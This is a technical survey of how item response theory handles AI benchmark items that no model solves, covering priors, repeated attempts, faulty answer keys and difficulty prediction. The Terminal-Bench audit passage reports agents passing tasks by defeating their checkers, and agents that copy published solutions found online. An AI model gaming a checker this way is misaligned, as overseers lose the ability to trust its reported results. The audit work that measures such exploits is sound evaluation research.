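The 2PL model adds a second way for the estimate to diverge. A solver of ability θ has log-odds of success a(θ − b), where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. To predict that every solver fails, the analyst can raise b, or set b just above the strongest solver's ability and raise a. Many combinations of a and b fit almost equally well, and they form a long ridge in the likelihood that rises gently without reaching a peak.

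*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on building or changing games inside Roblox Studio, the development tool of the gaming platform Roblox. Thirteen models attempted each of 84 core tasks 16 times. Six tasks were never solved, in 208 attempts each. One was to make players lose health when they enter a fenced yard, and another was to give a warning when a racing driver is going the wrong way.

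Each of the six unsolved tasks has a human-written solution that passes the automatic checks, so none of them is faulty in the sense of being impossible to pass. An item can therefore be well within human ability even if no AI system in a study solves it. The time limit explains few of the failures, since only 1.4% of all core attempts used the full 300 seconds. Even if all of those attempts had been on the six unsolved tasks, they would make up only about a fifth of the attempts on them.

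Turkel and colleagues fitted a 2PL model in which the difficulties share a mean and spread, as do the log discriminations. The model groups the solvers into four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM), and about 79% of the variation in ability lay between families. Their main prior favours a narrow range of difficulties, with a median of 0.34 for the standard deviation, but the fitted value was 1.5. When they refitted the model with much wider priors on both difficulty and discrimination, the standard deviation rose to 8.0. They held the variance of ability at 1 in both fits, so a given θ has the same meaning relative to the 13 models.

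The table gives the estimates for the six unsolved tasks and the chances of success that follow if we take those estimates at face value.

| | Main priors | Wider priors |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty b | 2.3 | 11.8 |
| Discrimination a | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Product a × b | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Chance of success at θ = 0 | about 1 in 2 million | about 1 in 5 million |
| Chance of success at θ = 3 | 99% | about 1 in 90,000 |

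Although the two fits give difficulties that differ by a factor of five, the product of difficulty and discrimination hardly changes. An average model in the study therefore has practically no chance of solving these tasks under either fit. But a future model three standard deviations above the average would solve them almost every time under one fit and almost never under the other, so these difficulty estimates can't be used to predict when systems will solve the tasks.

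Even where the fits agree, their conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. If all 208 failures were independent attempts by equally able models, they would be consistent with a success rate of up to 1.4%. If each model's 16 runs all succeeded or failed together, that limit would be 21%. An estimate of one in millions comes from the form of the statistical model and its priors.

Turkel and colleagues state in the appendix that they count zero successes in 16 attempts as half a success, to keep the difficulties finite, but the published values look much more like a fit to the raw zeros. Half a success in 16 is a rate of 3%, or log-odds of −3.4, for all 13 models. A fit to those numbers should produce a low discrimination, with discrimination times difficulty near 3.4.

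The ridge also distorts comparisons between items. Under both sets of priors, the six unsolved tasks rank between 6th and 12th of the 84 by discrimination, although a task that every model fails does not separate any two models. A benchmark designer who kept the most discriminating tasks would keep all six. Separately, the highest difficulty (b) in a 2PL analysis need not belong to an unsolved task. Under the main priors, the unsolved tasks have difficulties of about 2.3, but the highest difficulty is 3.1, so at least one task that some model has solved is rated harder than all six. This can happen because models over a wide range of abilities may occasionally solve a task with low discrimination, even if an even chance of solving it requires much higher ability.

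Other priors move the estimate along the ridge differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response to a prompt as a correct answer, puts a normal prior on each item's intercept instead of its difficulty. In the usual form of the 2PL, the intercept is the log-odds of success at θ = 0, which equals −ab. This prior directly constrains the product ab, and a separate prior on discrimination determines how the product divides into a and b. For a prompt that every model fails, the estimate of b would still result from these two priors.

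### Reporting an unsolved item

The simplest defensible result is a lower bound on the item's difficulty, as long as the analyst also reports the solvers' abilities, the number of attempts, and how many independent failures those attempts are equivalent to. The bound also depends on the link function, which converts the failure rate into logits. Treating bounds as estimates can mislead readers who compare items, because an item with a bound of 7.8 after 1,000 failures may be easier than one with a bound of 3.05 after ten.

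When the same solvers have tried every item equally often, the unsolved items have identical records in the response matrix, so the analyst can tie them at the top of the difficulty ranking. Under the Rasch model, they rank as harder than every item with a success. If items differ in discrimination, "unsolved by these systems" is a safer label than "hardest". Ranking the unsolved items against each other requires new evidence, such as a single success by a stronger system or a prediction from the text of the problem.

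If a later calculation needs a number for every item, the analyst can show the estimate under several priors, including one wide enough to let the estimates for unsolved items shift. Turkel and colleagues compared their main priors with a wider set on 84 tasks. The rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.999 for both difficulty and discrimination, but the range of difficulties grew from about 5 logits to 27 under the wider priors. The same seven tasks had discrimination clearly above the median under both sets. A fixed cut-off on discrimination could instead have selected all seven under the main priors and none under the wider ones.

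## Items that one system solves, and very low success rates

A single success gives an item a finite difficulty estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the one result. Suppose ten solvers at θ = 2 each attempt an item once and one succeeds. The predicted number of successes must equal one, so each solver's chance is 10%, and the estimated difficulty b is 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2, with a standard error of 1.05. If the success was a grading mistake, there is no finite estimate, only the lower bound of 3.05 from ten failures. If two of the ten solvers had succeeded instead of one, b would be 3.4.

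The uncertainty is also lopsided, which the standard error doesn't show. For one success in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0.25% to 44.5%, which puts b between 2.2 and 8.0.

### Why it doesn't matter who succeeded

Suppose three solvers, with abilities of −2, 0 and 2, attempt an item once each and exactly one succeeds. The Rasch model puts b at 1.1, whichever solver it was. The item's difficulty cancels out, as it does when exactly one of two candidates passes a test. A solver's chance of being the only one to succeed is its odds, e^θ/e^b, multiplied by the chance that all three fail, and only e^θ differs between solvers. Given exactly one success, the chance that it belongs to solver j is

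e^(θ_j) / (e^(θ_1) + e^(θ_2) + e^(θ_3))

If exactly one of the three systems solves an item, the strongest has an 87% chance of being the one that did, the middle one 12% and the weakest 1.6%. The formula for these probabilities doesn't include the item's difficulty, b, so knowing which system succeeded adds no information about b beyond the fact that only one did. The number of successes is therefore a sufficient statistic for the item's difficulty.

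This holds when every solver attempts every item equally often. Sun and colleagues argue against using an item's average failure rate as its difficulty, because difficulty should depend on how capable the systems that solve the item are. But with complete data, the Rasch model they chose ranks items exactly as the failure rate does and changes only the spacing between them. The solvers' abilities affect the ranking when different solvers attempt different items.

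In the 2PL, aθ replaces θ in the formula, so the identity of the lone solver is evidence about the item's discrimination a.

| Discrimination a | Strongest solver | Middle solver | Weakest solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

A lone success by the weakest solver therefore points to low discrimination. Without priors, if only the strongest solver succeeds, the best fit has unlimited discrimination, and b could be anywhere between 0 and 2. If only the weakest succeeds, again without priors, and a can't be negative, the best fit approaches a flat curve on which every solver has a one-in-three chance. The value of b is then far higher than in the first case, about 7 when a is 0.1 and about 69 when a is 0.01.

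### Guesses, leaks and special strengths

One way for a weak solver to succeed alone is to guess. Dhar and colleagues write the three-parameter model, which allows for this, as

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where c is the chance of success for a solver with minimal ability. If we set c to 5% and a to 1 for the item that one solver in ten solved, b rises from 4.2 to 4.9. If c is 10% or more, guessing alone accounts for the success, and b again has no finite estimate. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes grammar questions with two possible answers, chosen because they had tricked at least two models. Every question had at least one correct answer across all models and runs, as chance alone would predict with so many attempts.

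A solver can also look up the answer instead of working it out. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave seven AI agents 40 recently solved research problems in mathematics and asked for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With access to the live web, the agents produced 181 accepted proofs, and for 167 of them the agent had fetched a published solution. The agents failed Erdős problem 152 in all 28 attempts without the live web but solved it in 11 of 14 attempts with web access. The 28 failures alone set no upper limit on the problem's difficulty, while the attempts with web access place it 1.3 logits below the typical agent's ability.

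Both figures are correct if a model with web access counts as a different solver, but the second measures how hard the proof is to find online. Turning off web access doesn't remove leaks from training data, so Yao and colleagues also report each model's results without the problems it might have seen solved or those an earlier model from the same company had solved.

A weak solver's success can also be genuine. The 2PL assumes that a more capable model has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops that assumption by placing models and items on a map and giving each model a better chance on nearby items. A single success is very weak evidence that a model is near an item, so repeating the attempt is a sensible first step.

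### When one model solves nearly everything the others solve

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics texts. For each task, a model received a theorem stated in Lean and an informal proof, and had to write the Lean proof, often after building missing definitions and lemmas. A computer checks the proof, which makes succeeding by a lucky guess practically impossible. Each model had one run per task, with a budget of $200.

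Every model solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks went unsolved. GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the nine models to solve another 66. It solved 281 of the 282 tasks that any model solved, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 211. The models' results were close to nested. In 30 of the 36 pairs, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved.

Psychometricians call a perfectly nested pattern a Guttman scale. It is an extreme case of separation, so it determines the order of solvers and items but none of the distances between them. At the top, AutoformBench is one result away from this pattern. A Rasch fit without a prior uses only the 153 tasks on which the models' results differed. GPT-6 Astra failed one of these, so the fit must predict exactly one failure for it. Almost all of that prediction comes from the 66 tasks that it alone solved, at about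 1.5% each, which puts GPT-6 Astra 4.2 logits above them. Because each of these tasks was solved only once, the other eight models' chances on it must add up to about 1.5%, so each task is at least 4.2 logits above Opus 5.

The fit therefore places GPT-6 Astra at least 8.3 logits, or about 1,450 Elo points, above the runner-up. If it had solved the one task that it missed and others solved, this distance would be infinite. Missing one more such task would reduce the distance by about 1.4 logits. The data support the order of the two models well, but the distance between them is close to arbitrary.

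The 66 tasks also get the same difficulty estimate, although some may be barely beyond Opus 5's ability and others near GPT-6 Astra's limit. Solution length might help separate them. Across GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions, Arnal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.84 between proof length and the number of models that solved the task.

Few of these tasks seem to have middling success rates. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on 72 tasks, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would get the same result in all three runs only a quarter of the time. However, three runs can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 2%.

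Other benchmarks are much less orderly. In September 2026, nine model configurations attempted the 100 research-level questions of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* once each. Together they solved 96, and at least two configurations solved each of these. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 software engineering tasks. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had statistically indistinguishable average scores, but their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Opus 5.5 scored higher on eight of these and GPT-6 Astra on six.

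### Turning a zero into a small rate

More attempts can reveal a low success rate on questions that at first appear unsolved. Of the Leipzig questions, 41 had no correct answer after ten models had each made one attempt. After three of those models had made 20 attempts at every question, only 16 still had none. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 20 of the questions in only one to four of its 20 attempts, so a single attempt at any of these would usually have failed.

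One success in 1,000 attempts by a system of ability θ = 2 gives a difficulty estimate of b = 2 + ln 999, or about 8.9. The standard error is 1.0, hardly better than for one success in ten attempts, because at low success rates it is about 1/√s for s successes, regardless of the number of failures. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 25 successes, or about 25,000 attempts at this rate. The estimate also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the item follows the standard Rasch curve. With a discrimination of 2 the same data give 5.5, and with 0.5 they give 15.8. A guessing rate of 1 in 1,000 would also be enough to explain the result.

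An early experiment in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) drew up to 10,000 answers per question from four small models. With enough tries, the models solved most questions on two tasks that had looked too hard for them, one about films described in emoji and one about dates. Because the answers are short, luck probably explains some of the successes.

Items with low success rates also affect how a benchmark's average success rate changes with repeated attempts. If a solver's chance on an item is p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet for many benchmarks, the negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts falls much more slowly, as a power law k^(−β). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this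 by a tail of items with tiny success rates, which make up a growing share of the remaining failures as k increases. They proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of items with success rate p is proportional to p^(β − 1) near zero. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar link in a simplified mathematical model of learning.

An item with a tiny success rate p is about ln(1/p) logits above the solver's ability, so this result implies that difficulty has an exponential tail on the logit scale. If β were 0.3, each further logit would contain 26% fewer items than the one before. A bell-curve prior makes very hard items much rarer than an exponential tail does.

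With n attempts per item, success rates well below 1/n are too low to measure, but Schaeffer and colleagues count the items in that region and fit a distribution that puts the same share of items there. The fitted distribution can be used to estimate how many unsolved items are slightly out of reach and how many are far out of reach, but not to identify which are which. The estimate assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape where there are no data.

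Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a distribution of success rates directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and allocate further attempts to the hardest items. They checked their predictions against 10,000 attempts per item and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods, but on real data they had trouble isolating the benefit of focusing attempts on the hardest items. Their method assumes that every item has a success rate above zero, so it would treat an impossible item as a very hard one.

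### One attempt or a whole budget

Difficulty also depends on what counts as a success. If an item counts as solved when at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The table shows the difficulty of three items under this definition, keeping the solver at θ = 2.

| Attempts allowed | Item with p = 50% | Item with p = 10% | Item with p = 0.1% |
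|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | −4.9 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 100 | −67 | −8.5 | 4.3 |

Allowing 100 attempts instead of one stretches the scale rather than just shifting it. The distance between the easiest and hardest items grows from 6.9 logits to about 72, so if the Rasch curve describes single attempts, it can't also describe success within 100 attempts. A response matrix that mixes the two kinds of result combines two different scales.

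The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of systems. In the 20-run test on the Leipzig questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 20% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 15%, but Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, compared with 40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5.

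The average success rate per run can't be converted into the share of tasks a system solves at least once, or every time, because success rates vary so much between tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of individual runs. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would pass at least one run in eight on almost every task and all eight on about 5% of tasks. It actually passed at least one run on 87% of tasks and all eight on 44%.

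A single attempt by an AI agent may include many tries. In AutoformBench, a model can test a proof, read the error messages and revise it until it reaches its spending limit. Of the 230 tasks that required only one proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 this way, but only six when it had to answer in one go without tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 of the 341 tasks before its conversation first grew too long and had to be summarised, and 180 by the end. Agents can also leave most of a budget unused. Yao and colleagues gave each agent three hours per problem, but some typically stopped within minutes. When the researchers kept prompting the agents to continue, the number of problems GPT-6.1-sol solved without web access rose from two to seven.

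Success within a budget is useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded once in 32 attempts at a computing task. When asked to judge its own attempts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes, and the solution it chose passed 3% of the time. A larger model, GLM-5.2, always picked the successful attempt.

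## Telling a hard item from a broken one

All of these difficulty estimates assume that a correct solution would have counted as a success. That assumption can fail when the answer key is wrong, the question leaves out information the solver needs, or the program that checks answers rejects correct ones. Even the best solvers then fail, and the item's row in the response matrix has the same zeros as the row of an extremely hard item. The fit uses only this matrix, so it can't distinguish a broken item from an extremely hard one.

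### Why faults collect at the top

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 100 of them are broken in a way that no solver can get around. If current models solve all but 180 of the 900 sound items, 280 items are unsolved, and 36% of those are broken. Later models might solve all but 18 of the sound items, leaving 118 unsolved items, of which 85% are broken. The broken share rises because models solve more of the sound items while the number of broken ones stays the same.

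In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for this pattern in four medical benchmarks. They used AI reviewers to audit the answer keys in two passes, and grouped the questions by how twelve models did on them. Objections survived both passes for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, for 60 of 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and for none of 60 that all twelve solved. Only 18 of the 65 had a plainly wrong key. Another 24 were ambiguous, 22 had a second defensible answer, and one had an outdated key.

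An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the models that failed, and so object to a correct answer key. In 45 of the 65 cases, the reviewer gave the same answer as at least eight of the twelve models. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions for clinicians to check, so the 61% rate among the unsolved questions is provisional.

### The Terminal-Bench audit

Terminal-Bench 3 is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audits the benchmark's production record, which covers 1,081 pull requests (proposed additions or changes), 639 scored tasks, 28,801 runs and $105,933 in agent spending. In 21,219 of the runs, an agent attempted the task in the ordinary way. Another 4,668 runs tested the checker by asking the agent to pass by any available route. The remaining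 runs were controls, of which 1,605 used the task author's reference solution and 1,309 submitted nothing.

An honest pass is an ordinary run that the checker accepts, and 125 tasks had none. For each one, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues went through the following conditions in order and stopped at the first that applied.

| Condition | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reference solution fails | Broken oracle | 14 |
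| Infrastructure faults account for at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| Independent evidence shows that a run can pass by defeating the checker | Exploit-only-passable | 4 |
| At least one run of the reference solution is on record, and all such runs pass | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| None of the above | Uncertified solvability | 21 |

The first three groups have a documented fault and make up 21% of the 125 tasks. The 21 uncertified tasks have no successful run of the reference solution on record, which may be a gap in the records rather than a fault. If all of them were faulty, the share would rise to 38%.

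Tasks can have a success rate of zero for very different reasons. Agents failed the task iron-codex 33 times, and half of those runs used more than 275,000 output tokens. Its reference solution passes, so it stays in the certified group. On pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure faults ended all 18 ordinary attempts before the agent had done any real work. A Rasch fit would give both tasks a high difficulty, although the second has hardly been attempted.

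The main result doesn't depend much on the 50% threshold for infrastructure faults, since nearby thresholds changed the labels of only one to three tasks. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker, because the reference solution has run only once for 53 of the 78 certified tasks. The automatic judges agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs.

A more serious limitation is that the screen doesn't check for missing information. A task's author knows what the checker expects, so the reference solution can pass even if the instructions leave out a requirement that no agent could guess. The six unsolved OpenGameEval tasks could also have missing requirements, even though their human-written solutions pass. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest giving agents small hints while keeping everything else fixed, but have not run this experiment. If a small hint reliably turned failure into success,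 the task might have lacked context rather than been hard.

Tasks that reviewers rejected suggest that the problem is common. Among 555 pull requests closed without acceptance, agents passed the ambiguous or underspecified tasks 17% of the time on average and the broken or unpredictable ones 18% of the time, rates typical of hard tasks. Agents passed tasks with checkers they could fool 41% of the time on average, so a faulty checker can also make a task look easier than it is.

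For tasks with at least one honest pass, the number of output tokens used in a pass gives some further information. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recorded the fewest output tokens used in any honest pass on each of 346 tasks. The median was 24,829 for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for the rest. This measure is unavailable for the 125 unsolved tasks because they have no honest passes.

### What statistics can detect

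The four-parameter model adds a ceiling to the success curve:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is still the guessing rate, and d is the upper asymptote, the success rate that a solver approaches as its ability grows without limit. In the models discussed so far, d is 1. In 1981, Barton and Lord let d fall below 1 to allow for careless mistakes by able people. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls d an item's feasibility. If d is 0.3, even a perfect solver would get credit only 30% of the time, which suggests a fault in the item.

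*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the ceiling of an item's curve, d, to test for wrong labels. Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. With d at 0, the curve falls as ability rises, as it would if stronger models moved away from a wrong answer key. The data came from 114 models and 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found wrong labels in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those where either answer was defensible. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models missed them, reached 91.5%.

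The test needs many solvers. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong labels when the test used all 114 models, but only 71% did when it used seven. Many studies of very hard tasks include only about seven frontier systems. The test also flags some sound items. On six graduate-level science questions that Land and Bikel treated as correct, weak models seem to have guessed almost at random, while strong ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. They conclude that response data cannot distinguish such questions from ones with a wrong answer key, so the flags can only show a reviewer which items to check.

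Item-fit checks test whether the pattern of successes matches the solvers' abilities. Suppose ten solvers with ability θ = 0 and ten with θ = 2 each attempt an item once, and only three succeed, all from the weaker group. Under the Rasch model, if exactly three of the 20 succeed, the chance that all three are from the weaker group is about 0.16%. Either the item has a fault or it measures something other than the shared ability.

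Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used correlations to find flawed items. Under the Rasch model, success on an item should correlate positively with a solver's total score and with success on every other item. They flagged, across nine benchmarks, items that departed from this pattern, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

All of these methods need some successes, so none of them works on zero-solver items:

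- In the four-parameter model, a ceiling of 0 predicts universal failure, but so does a ceiling of 1 with a high enough difficulty. Without a limit on difficulty, the two curves fit equally well.
- A correlation divides by the spread of the item's results. When every result is a failure, the spread is zero and the correlation is undefined.
- Only one pattern of results contains no successes. Given that total, its probability is 100% at any set of abilities, so it can never count as a misfit.

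Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items from their fit because every generative model gave the same answer. Most were items that every model got right, and Land and Bikel separately examined those that every model got wrong.

A matrix of zeros and ones discards the information in solvers' wrong answers. If solvers give many different wrong answers, the item is probably confusing or hard, whereas if they agree on one, the key might be wrong. The medical audit only weakly supports this idea. Objections survived for 59 of the 94 unsolved questions on which at least eight models agreed on one wrong answer (63%), and for six of the other 13 (46%). Kim and colleagues also found that strong models share many of their errors, so models may agree on a wrong answer even when the key is right.

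The remaining option is to check questions by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, describes a manual review of every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not received.

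### Error rates in very hard question sets

Selecting questions that models fail raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. If organisers keep only the questions the models fail, 21% of them will have a wrong key. *Humanity's Last Exam* used this kind of screen, followed by expert review.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with domain experts and AI models. It accepted 668 (27%) as released, revised 1,143 (46%), and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. A revised or uncertain question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Some revisions dealt with the wording or the reference solution, and a question counts as uncertain when experts disagree or the right specialist is not available. After correction, eight models gained 30 to 40 percentage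 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, and 7 to 10 points overall. If scores on other questions did not change, the faulty ones would make up about a quarter of the set.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower rate among physics questions. Of the 99 questions examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue assumes a limit of 10 million load cycles, but 1 million is equally standard, so a solver who chose the lower limit would fail despite sound reasoning.

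FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its questions. In May 2026 its maintainer, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of the original 350, so a perfect solver could have failed up to 42% of the original benchmark.

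Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4, the tier meant to be hardest, compared with 128 of the 300 (43%) in the other tiers. The errors were therefore not concentrated in Tier 4. Faults are more common among items with high measured difficulty, which can be quite different from intended difficulty.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. That makes sense if a wrong key lowers every model's score by about the same amount. But an item's difficulty can change even when the ranking doesn't, because correcting the item can move it from unsolved to easy. Rankings can also change when the best scores are close together. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the revision of a set of school mathematics problems, about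 5% of which were invalid.

A success on a faulty item can also mislead. Land and Bikel found one reward model, a system trained to score the quality of answers, that agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks. If such a model were the only one to "solve" a broken item, the item would get a finite difficulty estimate that gave no sign of the fault.

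### Certifying an unsolved item

An unsolved item is evidence of difficulty only if there is some assurance that a solution exists and that the checker would accept it. One option is to replace the answer key with a proof that a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A solver has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Five AI systems had up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3%, and the others resolved none.

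A false conjecture is still a solvable item because a disproof also counts. A conjecture independent of Lean's axioms would not be solvable, since neither it nor its negation has a proof from them. The Lean statement could also misrepresent the original problem, so Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős problems, reviewed the statements that software had translated. Even a sound Lean item may measure more than mathematical ability. A system might find the right argument and still fail because Lean's library lacks the standard results the argument relies on.

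Other open problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. A program can confirm that a proposed object works, but it can't establish in advance that one exists. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of such problems, are unsolvable. In July 2026 its maintainers removed two problems because the checkers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution that a checker accepts enters the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

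An author can guarantee that an item has a solution, and that its answer key is correct, by building the item from the answer. For example, anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, even if nobody else can find them. Because the author never has to solve the problem, the method suits items no human can solve, but it works only for problems that are much easier to create than to solve.

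A human-written solution also shows that an item is solvable, but it usually puts the item below the human ceiling. First Proof, for example, uses research problems its contributors have already solved in unpublished work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Terminal-Bench's certified tasks have the same limitation if people wrote their reference solutions.

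Finally, a later solution can show that an item was sound. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, according to Epoch AI (2026). Those solutions came after the published training cutoffs of every model that Epoch AI had tested, so the models could not have learned them in training. Earlier failures on these 17 problems therefore count as failures on solvable items. Easier problems are solved first, so researchers have to use the other methods to check the ones that stay unsolved longest.

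## Predicting difficulty from an item's text, judged demands or human working time

Proof that an unsolved item has a solution doesn't tell us how hard the item is. Failures give only a lower bound on its difficulty, so a more precise estimate has to use something else about the item, such as its wording, the skills it seems to demand, or the time an expert needs for it. The analyst fits difficulties b to the items that some systems solve, finds the line that best relates them to an observable property x, and reads off the line's value for the unsolved item:

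predicted b = w × x + c

With many properties, w × x becomes a weighted sum. The prediction can serve as an informed prior for the item's difficulty, and failed attempts at the item then raise the estimate.

Leaving out unsolved items before fitting the line biases it. Suppose the items with a certain value of x have difficulties centred on 5, with a standard deviation of one logit, and systems solve only those below 5. Only the easier half remains, with an average difficulty of 4.2. Few items drop out at lower values of x, so the line rises too slowly and underestimates the difficulty of hard items.

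### Predictions from text

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 172 language models to questions from 22 datasets. Llama-3-8B converted each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. Truong and colleagues then fitted a linear formula that predicts a question's Rasch difficulty from its embedding. On randomly chosen test questions, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties fitted to the models' answers. But Truong and colleagues had removed every question on which all models got the same result, so the training and test sets contained no unsolved questions.

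Truong and colleagues suggest that a question is hard for language models when similar text is rare in their training data, a hypothesis they leave for later work. If they are right, a hard problem written in familiar language could look easy. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of school algebra, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

Coding tasks provide more material for predicting difficulty than a question does. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools. They fitted Rasch difficulties to four coding benchmarks and then predicted them with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. The inputs included embeddings and ratings from a language model, which read each task's problem statement, code,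 tests and reference solution and then graded the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

The table shows results with the ratings alone. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5. The baseline uses only average success rates, with no information about individual tasks.

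| Held-out tasks | AUC of baseline | AUC with predicted difficulties | AUC with difficulties fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, random tasks | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| SWE-bench Pro, whole benchmark | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSO, random tasks | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GSO, whole benchmark | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that remained in the training data, and GSO, which asks agents to speed up programs, is also very hard. Holding out a whole benchmark therefore comes closer than holding out random tasks to predicting the difficulty of tasks harder than those in the training data. However, the AUC doesn't test whether the overall level of predicted difficulty is right. Adding five logits to every predicted difficulty in the held-out benchmark would leave the AUC unchanged, because the scores of successes and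 failures would fall by the same amount.

Some of the accuracy also comes from the reference solution, which an open problem does not have. On random GSO tasks, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when the rater could not see the solution, and to 0.71 when it saw only the problem statement.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows another weakness of the AUC. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a predictor can score well without using any information about the tasks. Across 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average produced 0.806. Using the fitted difficulties produced 0.937.

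Krsteski and Meyer therefore standardised the difficulties within each benchmark and measured how well their predictions ranked the tasks. They based the predictions on embeddings, the structure of each task and the uncertainty of language models. To measure that uncertainty, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a short piece of reasoning about each task, then recorded how unsure five small models were of the next token as they read it. The rank correlation was 0.40 on random held-out tasks and 0.23 on held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.09 and 0.10 when they used only the length of the task description.

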